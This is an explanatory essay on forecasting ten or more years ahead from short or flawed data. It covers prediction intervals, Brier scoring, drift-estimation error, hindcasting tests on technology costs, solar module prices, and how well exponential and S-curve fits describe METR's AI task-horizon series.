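# Long-run forecasting with inadequate data

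## What a long-run forecast needs from its data

Long-run forecasting means predicting, ten years or more in advance, whether an event will happen or how large some quantity will be. Governments, companies and investors use such forecasts to make decisions whose effects take decades to appear. For example, the United States Congressional Budget Office forecasts productivity and economic growth over 75 years to help judge whether the Social Security trust fund will stay solvent (Müller and Watson, *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, 2016). The forecast horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the date it concerns.

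Every forecast has to draw on past data, and at horizons this long there is usually little of it. Müller and Watson's quarterly figures for American growth ran from 1947 to 2014, so a 75-year forecast made then would cover a longer period than the data did.

### Points, probabilities and intervals

An imaginary ferry company wants to know how its business will look in twenty years. It could ask for a point forecast, which is a single number, such as 1.5 million passengers a year. It could ask for the probability of an event, such as a 30% chance that the ferry will have stopped running. Or it could ask for a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 0.9 to 2.1 million passengers a year with 95% probability.

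A point forecast alone doesn't show the company how far off it may be. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes the usual way to show this. The forecaster estimates the standard deviation of the forecast error (roughly, its typical size) and multiplies it to get the distance from the point forecast to each end of the interval. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the multiplier is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1.28 for an 80% interval. A standard deviation of 0.3 million passengers gives the ferry company the range above, and an 80% interval would run from about 1.1 to 1.9 million.

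Chatfield distinguishes prediction intervals from confidence intervals, which describe uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true average growth rate of ferry traffic. A ferry company that knew this average exactly still could not know next year's total, because it would also depend on whether the summer was good or bad. A forecaster who reports only the uncertainty about the average therefore understates the uncertainty in the forecast.

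The stated probability can also be wrong. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and about 95% of outcomes fall inside her 95% intervals. Chatfield's review of the evidence found that intervals tend to be too narrow in practice, with more than 5% of outcomes falling outside the 95% range.

### Scoring a probability forecast

A single 30% forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since it allows for both outcomes. Over many forecasts a score becomes possible, and the best known is the Brier score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes the modern version: write down 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, square the difference, and take the average over all the forecasts. In symbols, with *p* for the probability, *o* for the outcome and *n* for the number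 of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Suppose she faces ten events that she cannot tell apart in advance, and eight of them happen. Her score depends on the single probability she gave to each event.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Average over the ten |
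|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

A forecast of 80%, the frequency with which the events occurred, gets the best score. Claiming more certainty worsens the score overall, because squaring penalizes confident misses heavily. Brier (1950), who invented the score, saw this as its main merit. He wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself".

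Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, illustrated the score with ten real forecasts of rain. His original formula counted both the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. The ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have scored 0.42 at best, by saying 30% every time.

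That 30% is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, the set of cases the forecaster treats as comparable. Nobody knows the base rate of the next ten occasions in advance, so in practice the forecaster estimates it from older records. Brier calculated that if those records had suggested 20%, a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44. The real forecasts removed about 55% of the error of the best constant forecast, and this proportional improvement is more informative than the raw score of 0.19.

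A forecaster can get a good raw score by picking easy questions. If an event happens once in a hundred times, always saying 1% gives a modern Brier score of about 0.01 without any insight. If it happens half the time, always saying 50% gives 0.25. For this reason NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, advises against comparing Brier scores across different samples. Counting correct answers is even more misleading. Murphy, a specialist in checking forecasts, recounts that Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published tornado forecasts in 1884 that were more than 95% correct. Tornadoes are so rare that forecasting "no tornado" every day would also have been right nearly every time.

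Good calibration has a similar limit, since anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. Brier argued that the most useful forecasts are close to 0% or 100% and still match how often the events happen.

All of this requires enough questions with clear answers. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score this prediction because it gives no threshold for "reliable". Most of the old long-range forecasts he looked at also lacked probabilities. A new experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years to produce its first result, so a long-run forecaster gets very little of the feedback that lets a weather forecaster correct her probabilities.

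### A level, a rate and a reason

A forecaster takes three things from the past: a level, a rate of change, and a reason to think that the process behind the numbers will continue. Suppose a ferry between an island and the mainland carries 1 million passengers a year, and traffic has grown by 2% a year because the island's population is rising and there is no other way to cross. If that growth continues for another 20 years, the ferry will carry about 1.49 million passengers a year.

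Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor each period. The quantity doubles at regular intervals (every 35 years at 2% a year) and follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Drift is the average change per period, usually measured on that scale.

A mistake about the level causes the same percentage error at every horizon, whereas a mistake about the growth rate compounds. If the company has overcounted its passengers by 10%, its forecast will be 10% too high both next year and in twenty years. If it assumes 2% growth and the true rate is 3%, its forecast will be only 1% too low after one year but 18% too low after twenty, and this error will exceed the one from overcounting after about eleven years. The error in the growth rate is likely to be larger when the drift is estimated from fewer years of data.

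A structural break is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, after which the old trend no longer holds. For example, when a bridge opens and islanders start driving to the mainland, the old level and rate of ferry traffic are no longer useful for forecasting. Chatfield's examples are the sudden shifts in many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war. He also reports an exercise by the statistician David Draper, who examined ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. The models' predictions often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper's analysis suggested that only about 20% of the total uncertainty (measured as variance) was uncertainty about the future *given* a chosen model. Analysts normally report only that part.

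A ferry company cannot tell from its passenger counts whether a bridge is coming. It has to look for evidence in building plans, population figures, or a reference class of similar cases. If eight of ten similar islands lost their ferries within five years of getting a bridge, the company can start from a base rate of 80%. Muehlhauser thinks it is often best to start from a base rate when one is available, but he adds that his own organisation rarely had clear base-rate data for its forecasts, and that some of them concerned events that had never happened before.

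The reason behind a trend matters a great deal in measurements of AI progress. *Task horizon*, which the AI evaluation organisation METR calls "time horizon", is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To find the horizon, METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task and then fits a curve to each model's results (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

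METR (2026) reports that, in its original data, the task horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ten more years at that pace would multiply the horizon more than 100,000-fold. If today's figure were off by a factor of two, such a forecast would shift by only seven months, but being wrong about whether the doubling continues could make it worthless.

### Scarce data and poor data

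A forecaster may have too little data, or data that does not measure what she needs. These problems often occur together but call for different remedies.

Data are scarce when the series is short. The ferry opened six years ago, so the company has only six annual totals. Data are also scarce when there are few independent cases. Suppose the company finds four islands with new bridges, but one government built all four bridges in the same year, and petrol was unusually cheap in the years that followed. If the ferries there all closed, the closures are closer to one independent case than to four.

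Poor data can be plentiful. The trouble lies in how the numbers relate to the quantity of interest, and it comes in several varieties:

- Changing units. The company counted tickets until 2010 and people afterwards, and one family ticket used to cover four people.
- Proxies, or stand-ins. An analyst without passenger counts uses the ferry's fuel purchases, which drop when the company buys a more efficient boat.
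- Selected cases. A historian collects traffic records from ferry companies that are still in business, and so misses every line that went bankrupt.
- Measurement error. A deckhand counts heads and loses track on crowded days.
- Saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to show further improvement. The company tests its recruits on ten knots, and once everyone ties all ten, the scores cannot rise even if the recruits keep getting better.

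More observations help with scarcity and with random counting mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not with errors that always run in the same direction. The effect of such an error on a forecast depends on whether the error changes over time. If the deckhand misses a tenth of the passengers every year, the company will underestimate the level but get the growth rate right. If the share he misses falls from 20% to 5% over ten years, the records will overstate growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year. True growth was 2% a year, so the company will project nearly double the true rate forward for decades.

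Long horizons make poor data more likely, because definitions and measuring agencies change. Even a population forecast can be hard to check. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from age 15. Measures of AI have a shorter history but a similar problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

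### Counting independent periods

The comparable past events for a twenty-year forecast are twenty-year changes, and fifty years of annual records contain only two that do not overlap. The same records contain nearly fifty one-year changes, which is a lot of data for forecasting next year's change.

Starting a new twenty-year period every year turns fifty years of data into 31 periods, but they provide little more evidence than two periods that don't overlap. The periods starting in year 1 and year 2 share nineteen of their twenty years, so a single boom or war in those years affects both. Even if each year's growth were independent of the last, the averages of these two periods would have a correlation of 0.95. Once two separate periods have used forty of the fifty years, a third can add at most ten new years.

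If the data cover only two separate periods, the gap between them is the only direct evidence of how much such periods differ. Student's *t* distribution, the standard correction for estimating a spread from a small sample, then raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 12.7.

Economists with far better records have the same problem. Müller and Watson (2019), in *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, use 71 years of American quarterly data, which gives them 285 observations but only seven decades and fewer than three separate 25-year periods. They reduce the productivity growth series to its overall average and 14 other weighted averages that capture its slow swings, and discard swings shorter than about ten years. More frequent readings help little. For stock market volatility, they have 4,738 daily figures from 2000 to 2018, but they keep only 37 weighted averages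 to study swings of a year or longer.

Many standard models use quarter-to-quarter movements to learn about the long run. Müller and Watson accept that this is sensible if the same mechanism governs both, but warn that it can be seriously misleading otherwise. For example, daily ferry traffic mostly follows the weather and the school holidays, so a thousand days of traffic data are of very little use for forecasting the island's population in 2046.

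The other way to get more long periods is to go further back. Müller and Watson's series for the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound starts in 1791, which gives them 226 annual values and eleven separate twenty-year periods. Those periods span the gold standard, two world wars and the move to floating currencies, and it is debatable how many of them belong in one reference class. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) lists small samples and structural change, which it calls inevitable in the long run, among the main obstacles to long-term prediction. A longer record provides more periods, but it may include years that a different process produced. A forecaster who looks twenty years ahead from fifty years of records has at most two comparable periods, and only one if the process changed in the middle.

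## How error grows when a trend rests on few observations

A forecaster with only two comparable twenty-year periods can still average the yearly changes within them and assume that this average, called the drift, will continue. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how far off such a forecast is likely to be and compares the result with the historical costs of 53 technologies.

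### Future shocks and a misjudged drift

Farmer and Lafond work with the logarithm of a cost. Call the logarithm in year *t* *y*ₜ. Each year it moves by a fixed drift μ plus a random shock *n*ₜ:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

This is a random walk with drift. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. After a shock, the series does not tend to return to its earlier path. If the ferry company loses a tenth of its passengers in a stormy year, the next year's growth starts from the lower figure.

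The common alternative to a random walk is to fit a straight line through all the data and treat each year's distance from the line as temporary. Shocks then don't accumulate, so a forecast for twenty years ahead appears almost as reliable as one for next year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. The estimated drift is the average of the last *m* yearly changes. It depends only on the first and last values in that window, because the intermediate values cancel. She uses the intermediate values only to estimate how noisy the series is.

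If μ̂ is her estimate of the drift, her error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Future shocks partly cancel each other, so their sum over τ years has a variance of τ*K*² and a typical size of *K*√τ. Over twenty years, that is about 4.5 times the typical shock in a single year, and more past data does not reduce it.

The drift estimate is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same drift error in each of the τ years, so that error contributes a variance of *K*²τ²/*m*. Future shocks contribute another *K*²τ. They are independent of the past shocks that caused the drift error, so the variances add up to *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

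The drift error is the larger of the two once τ exceeds *m*. The ferry company has six annual totals and therefore five yearly changes, so *m* is 5. From the sixth year of its forecast, the error in its drift estimate contributes more to the forecast variance than yearly fluctuations in traffic do, and by the twentieth year it accounts for four-fifths of the total.

The forecaster doesn't know *K* either, and has to estimate it from the same *m* changes. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by this estimate, and the average of the squared result is

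((*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The fraction at the front of the formula accounts for the error in estimating the noise. Five consecutive years may happen to be calm, and a forecaster who relies on them will underestimate how large the forecast errors will be. With five changes, the fraction doubles the mean squared error, and with twenty it adds about 12%. With only three, the denominator is zero and the expected squared error is infinite.

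### Twenty years ahead from five changes

Suppose the ferry company estimates its yearly noise at 0.10 in logarithms, so that traffic typically ends the year about 10% above or below what the drift alone would give. To find how far the limits of a 95% interval lie from the central forecast, the company multiplies 0.10 by √(τ + τ²/*m*) and by the multiplier from Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. With *m* = 5 and τ = 20, the square root is 10 and the multiplier is 2.78, so each limit is 2.78 from the central forecast in logarithms. In terms of traffic, the limits are about 16 times the central forecast and one-sixteenth of it.

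| Yearly changes observed | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The company's central forecast was 1.49 million passengers. Its 95% interval would therefore run from about 93,000 to 24 million, which is too wide to help decide how many boats to buy. Twenty observed changes would narrow the interval to between about 400,000 and 5.6 million. More data would help much less after that, because even if the company knew its drift and noise exactly, future shocks alone would make the interval run from the central forecast divided by 2.4 to the forecast multiplied by 2.4.

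The company could easily report a much narrower interval by mistake. If it treats its estimates of drift and noise as exact, it will use the factor of 2.4 and report a range of 0.6 to 3.6 million. Allowing for the error in the drift raises the factor to 7.1, and allowing for the error in the noise raises it to 16. Farmer and Lafond note that the textbook formula for this family of models leaves out uncertainty about estimated parameters. That omission is one reason for the narrow intervals that Chatfield found in practice.

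### The hindcasting test

Hindcasting tests a forecasting method by predicting past outcomes from only the data available before they occurred. Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including memory chips and Japanese beer. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 annual values, too few to test a long-range forecast on any one technology.

Farmer and Lafond got around this by pooling errors from many technologies. Once the forecaster divides each error by the estimated noise of its own series, the formula above contains neither the drift nor the noise of the technology. The forecaster can then average errors for transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% a year, with errors for American milk, whose cost fell by 2% a year. Pooling requires the assumption, which Farmer and Lafond call bold, that every technology follows the same kind of random process and differs only in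 its drift and noise.

They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they started from every possible year in the record, estimated the drift from the previous five changes, and forecast the cost in every later year. They chose such a short window so that they could make many forecasts. They made 8,212 in all, of which 6,391 were for no more than twenty years ahead.

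The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that shocks in successive years resemble each other. When costs fall unusually fast in one year, they tend to do so again the next, so the shocks cancel less than independent shocks would.

Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the observed ones at nearly all horizons from one to twenty years. For a forecast based on twenty yearly changes with noise of 0.10, this adjustment would widen the 95% limits twenty years ahead from a factor of 3.8 to about 6.

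Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to produce the match, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A single value still had to fit twenty horizons at once, which could easily have failed, but 0.63 is suspiciously high. When they estimated θ from the individual series and averaged the results, they got only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value because it made the predicted errors too small. They point out that short series give poor estimates of θ, which could explain the gap. The higher value may also make up for other kinds of error, such as those from changes in the drift.

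With longer windows, the errors shrank roughly as they would if the drift had stayed constant. This result is relevant to whether forecasters should use older data that a different process may have produced. In these series, including the older years reduced the errors, at least for windows of up to 16 changes. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test longer windows.

### How much the test covers

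The 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. The number of forecasts from a series rises roughly with the square of its length, so the milk series, which covers 79 years, supplies about a fifth of the total. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a twenty-year forecast, and they yield 121 such forecasts, 54 of which are about milk.

Farmer and Lafond judged significance by simulating datasets with the same lengths and overlaps as the real one. Giving each technology equal weight made no qualitative difference, and dropping a random half of the technologies didn't change the pattern. These checks show that no single series drives the result, but they can't show how technologies missing from the dataset would have behaved.

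Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly by availability, and people are less likely to keep decades of cost records for a product that failed. They then dropped the 13 technologies that had not improved significantly, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear power, whose cost rose. They judged improvement over the whole record, which a forecaster partway through could not have seen. That forecaster might have extended a promising five-year decline that later stopped, and this test would leave out the resulting error.

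Of the 53 remaining series, 39 are for chemicals and metals. Most of the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis that upset many economic trends. A petrochemical forecast made in 1970 would have faced a much harder test if the data had run to 1990.

The units are also imperfect. Television sets improved greatly over the decades, so their price understates the progress. The cost of making power stations cleaner and safer hides improvements elsewhere in the plant. Some series record what producers spent and others what buyers paid. Farmer and Lafond argue that better data would probably make the forecasts more accurate. That is reasonable for the units, but the selection of technologies probably makes trends look more dependable than they are.

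Even in this favourable sample, costs at the longest horizons tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. The evidence for this bias comes only from horizons beyond eleven years, where few technologies remain to test. The method also assumes that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and uncertainty about the trend's shape adds to the errors counted here.

### The solar forecast of 2013

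Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules, meaning the panels without installation. Their data had 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and noise of 0.15. Starting from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity, they estimated a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be at least as high.

For 2025, their formula gives a central forecast of about $0.25 per watt and a 95% interval from $0.05 to $1.27, in 2013 dollars. The average spot price that year was $0.09, as TaiyangNews reports in *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Overall US prices rose by a little over a third between 2013 and 2025, so this is between $0.06 and $0.07 in 2013 dollars.

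The actual price falls inside the interval, near the bottom. The formula gave a price that low or lower a probability of roughly 5%, and the central forecast was almost four times the actual price. Without the allowance for autocorrelation, the lower end of the interval would have been about seven cents, and the actual price would have been at its edge or just outside. One success is weak evidence for the method, since the top of the interval is about 25 times the bottom.

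Solar module prices also vary by country. In the United States, modules cost about $0.28 per watt in early 2026, according to PV Tech's *PERC module prices up 20% in the US* (2026). That is about $0.20 in 2013 dollars, close to the central forecast of $0.22 for 2026. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) reports that modules and inverters together cost from $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, depending on the country. Whether solar prices fell far below the trend or stayed on it therefore depends on which country's prices are used.

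Even the standard historical series changes its definition of price. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources, and the most recent, which tracks modules sold in Europe, switches to a different price index at the end of 2013. Anyone who checks this forecast against the series is comparing prices that were measured in different ways.

Panel prices fell by 50% in 2023, according to pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). This exceeded the expected decline by about four standard deviations, which should almost never happen if shocks follow a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond had found little sign of such extreme shocks in their data. Prices fell sharply again in 2024, as one would expect with autocorrelated shocks, then rose by 9% in 2025.

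A glut of solar panels explains part of the fall in their price. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the world's factories could make 1,635 gigawatts of panels a year, although some production lines were out of date, while installers put up only 697 gigawatts. The price may rise again when the surplus clears, so the spot price probably exaggerates how much the cost of making panels has fallen.

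Wright's law, the main alternative to extrapolating costs over time, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods using the same five-change window and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one method's error was large, the other's was usually similar and in the same direction. In practice, the percentage also varies with the period measured. TaiyangNews gives a fall of 26% per doubling of shipments for 1976 to 2025, but 40.8% if the calculation starts in 2006.

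### When the drift itself changes

Farmer and Lafond's formula treats the drift as a fixed number that the forecaster doesn't know exactly, but a structural break changes the drift itself. If a bridge opens and ferry traffic goes from growing by 2% a year to shrinking by 10%, the forecast error grows every year, just as it would with a badly estimated drift. But a longer record would not have helped, because it would have given a more precise estimate of the trend before the bridge opened.

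Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks, but several of their series contain clear examples, and the resulting errors are part of the total that they matched by setting θ at 0.63. Their intervals therefore allow for breaks about as large and as frequent as those in their 53 series. They conclude that breaks are not common or severe enough to make forecasting hopeless. This is reassuring for someone forecasting the cost of a typical improving technology, but of little use to someone with a specific reason to expect a break, such as a ferry company that has heard rumours of a bridge.

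The drift can also change gradually. Suppose the ferry's growth rate moves up or down by about one percentage point each year, while the yearly noise is ten percentage points. The noise would hide these changes in a few years of data. Each change affects every later year, however, and over twenty years the changes add more variance to the forecast (0.29 in squared logarithms) than the noise does (0.20). Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a changing drift can make squared errors grow even faster than τ². They saw no strong sign of this in their hindcasts, but few of those reached twenty years.

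Economists often forecast further ahead, so they have more reason to worry about changes in the underlying rate. Müller and Watson allow for such changes when they calculate prediction intervals for average growth over the next 10 to 75 years. These intervals depend heavily on persistence, which is the degree to which one slow decade makes another likely. If growth has no persistence, its average over the next 25 years should be close to its long-run average. If growth is highly persistent, recent decades are a better guide and the interval has to be much wider. American inflation has had much larger slow swings than growth in income per person, so the same assumption about persistence would not suit both.

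A sample of 67 years contains very little information about persistence. A forecaster who assumes one degree of persistence when calculating an interval leaves out her uncertainty about that choice. Müller and Watson instead give each degree of persistence a starting probability, update these probabilities using the slow movements in the data, and combine the resulting forecasts. Diebold (2014), in *Discussion of Mueller and Watson*, lists their two important advances as this treatment of parameter uncertainty and the decision to ignore short-run movements.

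The combined interval is right on average across the starting probabilities, but it may be too narrow if the true persistence is one that seemed unlikely at the start. Economists can't determine the true persistence from the data, so Müller and Watson widen the interval until it contains the outcome at least as often as stated for every degree of persistence they consider. Of the ways to do this, they choose the one that keeps the intervals shortest on average.

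Testing intervals like these against real outcomes takes a very long record. Lunsford and West (2023) use data for 23 mostly developed countries, usually from the 1870s onwards, to construct forecasts of growth, inflation, productivity and interest rates up to fifty years ahead. They make each forecast as of a past date, starting between 1918 and 1939. This leaves about a century of outcomes for each series, or two separate fifty-year periods. Many of the 23 countries also went through the same depression and world war.

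## Why early data do not reveal the shape of a growth curve

Farmer and Lafond's intervals allow for a badly estimated growth rate, but they assume that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and few trends stay straight forever. If ferry traffic grows because more islanders find out about the ferry, it will slow once nearly all of them use it. A few years of steady growth are usually consistent with both an exponential curve and the bottom of an S-curve.

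### An exponential and a logistic curve

An exponential curve *E* grows at a constant rate. A logistic curve *L* starts at nearly the same rate, slows, and levels off at a ceiling:

*E*(*t*) = *C* e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀))

*L*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *r* is the initial growth rate, *C* is the logistic curve's ceiling, and *t*₀ is its midpoint, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The exponential has no ceiling, and *C* appears in its formula only to give both curves the same start. Long before the midpoint, the second term in the denominator of *L* is so large that adding 1 barely changes it, so the two formulas give nearly the same numbers.

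When the logistic curve has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling, the ratio between the curves is

*E*/*L* = 1 + e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)) = 1/(1 − *f*)

By then the logistic curve's growth rate has fallen from *r* to *r*(1 − *f*).

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential ÷ logistic | Growth rate left | Initial doubling times since 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 99% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 90% | 3.5 |
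| 50% | 2 | 50% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 10% | 9.8 |

When the logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher. The ferry company's typical yearly shock is about as large, so one ordinary year can hide the difference. Five years of such shocks typically add up to twice as much. The company also has to estimate *r* from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate removes much of the gap between the curves.

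Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling *C*, because at that stage *C* and the midpoint *t*₀ affect the curve only through the product *C* e^(−*rt*₀). Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives the same early curve, as does making the ceiling about a thousand times as high and moving the midpoint ten doubling times later. A forecaster can therefore measure the growth rate accurately without knowing where growth will end.

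The curves then separate quickly. While the logistic curve grows ninefold, from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, the exponential grows 81-fold. This takes 6.3 times the initial doubling time, which is less than four years for a quantity that starts by doubling every seven months, as METR's task horizon did.

### When several S-curves look like one exponential

A trend can also stay straight long after the technology that started it has stopped improving. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the airspeed record, which three or four generations of technology raised in turn. Each one improved until it reached a limit, and then the next replaced it.

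The official airspeed record was 204 km/h in 1913, 755 km/h in 1939 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. It grew about 5% a year over the first 26 years and nearly 6% a year over the next 26, so the three points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But propeller aircraft set the first two records, and a jet set the third. Piston-engined propeller aircraft were already near their limit in 1939, and fifty years later their record was only about 850 km/h.

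The airspeed record has risen only once since 1965, to 3,530 km/h in 1976. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1965 would have predicted nearly 90,000 km/h by 2026, about three times the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The essay attributes the plateau partly to the limits of ramjets (the record-holder, the SR-71, had turbojets that worked partly as ramjets at top speed) and partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything faster. The second reason seems more important. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew about twice as fast in 1967, but it did not qualify for the record because it took off under the wing of a bomber. Nobody could have predicted any of this from the speeds recorded up to 1965.

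On a logarithmic scale, each new technology adds a step that rises and then flattens. If each step begins as the last one flattens, the curve is a staircase, but with few data points or some noise it looks like a straight line. The trend continues only if someone invents the next technology in time.

When a forecaster doesn't know what drives a trend, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law as a default: expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the usual version, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more. The essay dates the current AI trend from 2019, so after seven years the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%. The rule assumes that the forecaster comes across the trend at a random point in its life. In 1965 it would have given the 52-year-old airspeed trend an 83% chance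 of lasting until 1976, but the trend ended sooner. One failure doesn't discredit an 83% forecast, but knowing something about engines would have been more useful than the rule.

### Four shapes for METR's series

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's task horizons as about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. When METR re-measured the newer models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole series stayed at seven months (196 days), but from 2024 onwards it was 89 days. Growth may have switched from one exponential to a faster one, or it may have been accelerating gradually.

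*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online in 2026, examined which growth curve fits the data. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The reanalysis combined these steps in one statistical model from educational testing. Each AI model gets an ability score, as a student would, and each task gets a difficulty score. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

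If ability rises in a straight line over time, the task horizon grows exponentially. The reanalysis compared the straight line with a quadratic, which makes the horizon grow superexponentially; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. It scored each curve by estimating how well the curve would predict results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, which the reanalysis treats as a tie, and the four curves were almost equally well calibrated.

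The forecasts differed much more. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, with the 95% interval in brackets. The longer threshold, 125 years of human work, comes from a forecast of when AI could automate coding.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
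| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes that its own curve shape is correct. A forecaster who chose the straight line would report June 2031 to October 2033 for the longer tasks and give almost no chance to December 2029, the quadratic's central date, and even less to "never". Draper found the same problem in the oil-price models, where most of the uncertainty lay in the choice of model. The intervals are too narrow even if the shape is right, as noted in the reanalysis, because it treats the human completion times as exact.

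The power law bent upwards, which is evidence against growth slower than exponential. But the S-curve, which also slows down, fitted about as well, so the evidence against a slowdown depends on which kind of slowdown the analyst allows for. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the starting assumptions.

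A METR staff member replied in the comments that the series goes back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full range best. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the scores came out even closer, within about three points of each other. However, a single smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink where the older models meet the newer ones.

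The other dispute was about a stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The reanalysis claimed that METR's figures were about ten times too high. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got figures about twice as high as METR's, and the reanalysis withdrew part of its explanation for the gap. The disagreement is large, but it concerns the level of the series. In the reanalysis, switching to the lower figures delayed the crossing dates by 10 to 20 months under each of the three unbounded shapes. For the 125-year tasks, the choice of shape mattered more than the choice of figures.

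### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was about as well supported as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the task horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. METR had also tried an S-curve and found a midpoint far in the future.

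Much of this difference probably comes from how they measured errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its trend line to the logarithms of the horizons. Least squares picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. If a curve gives twice the correct value for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, the error is 4 minutes, which adds 16 to the sum. If it gives twice the correct value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 162 minutes, the error adds 26,244. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors would count equally.

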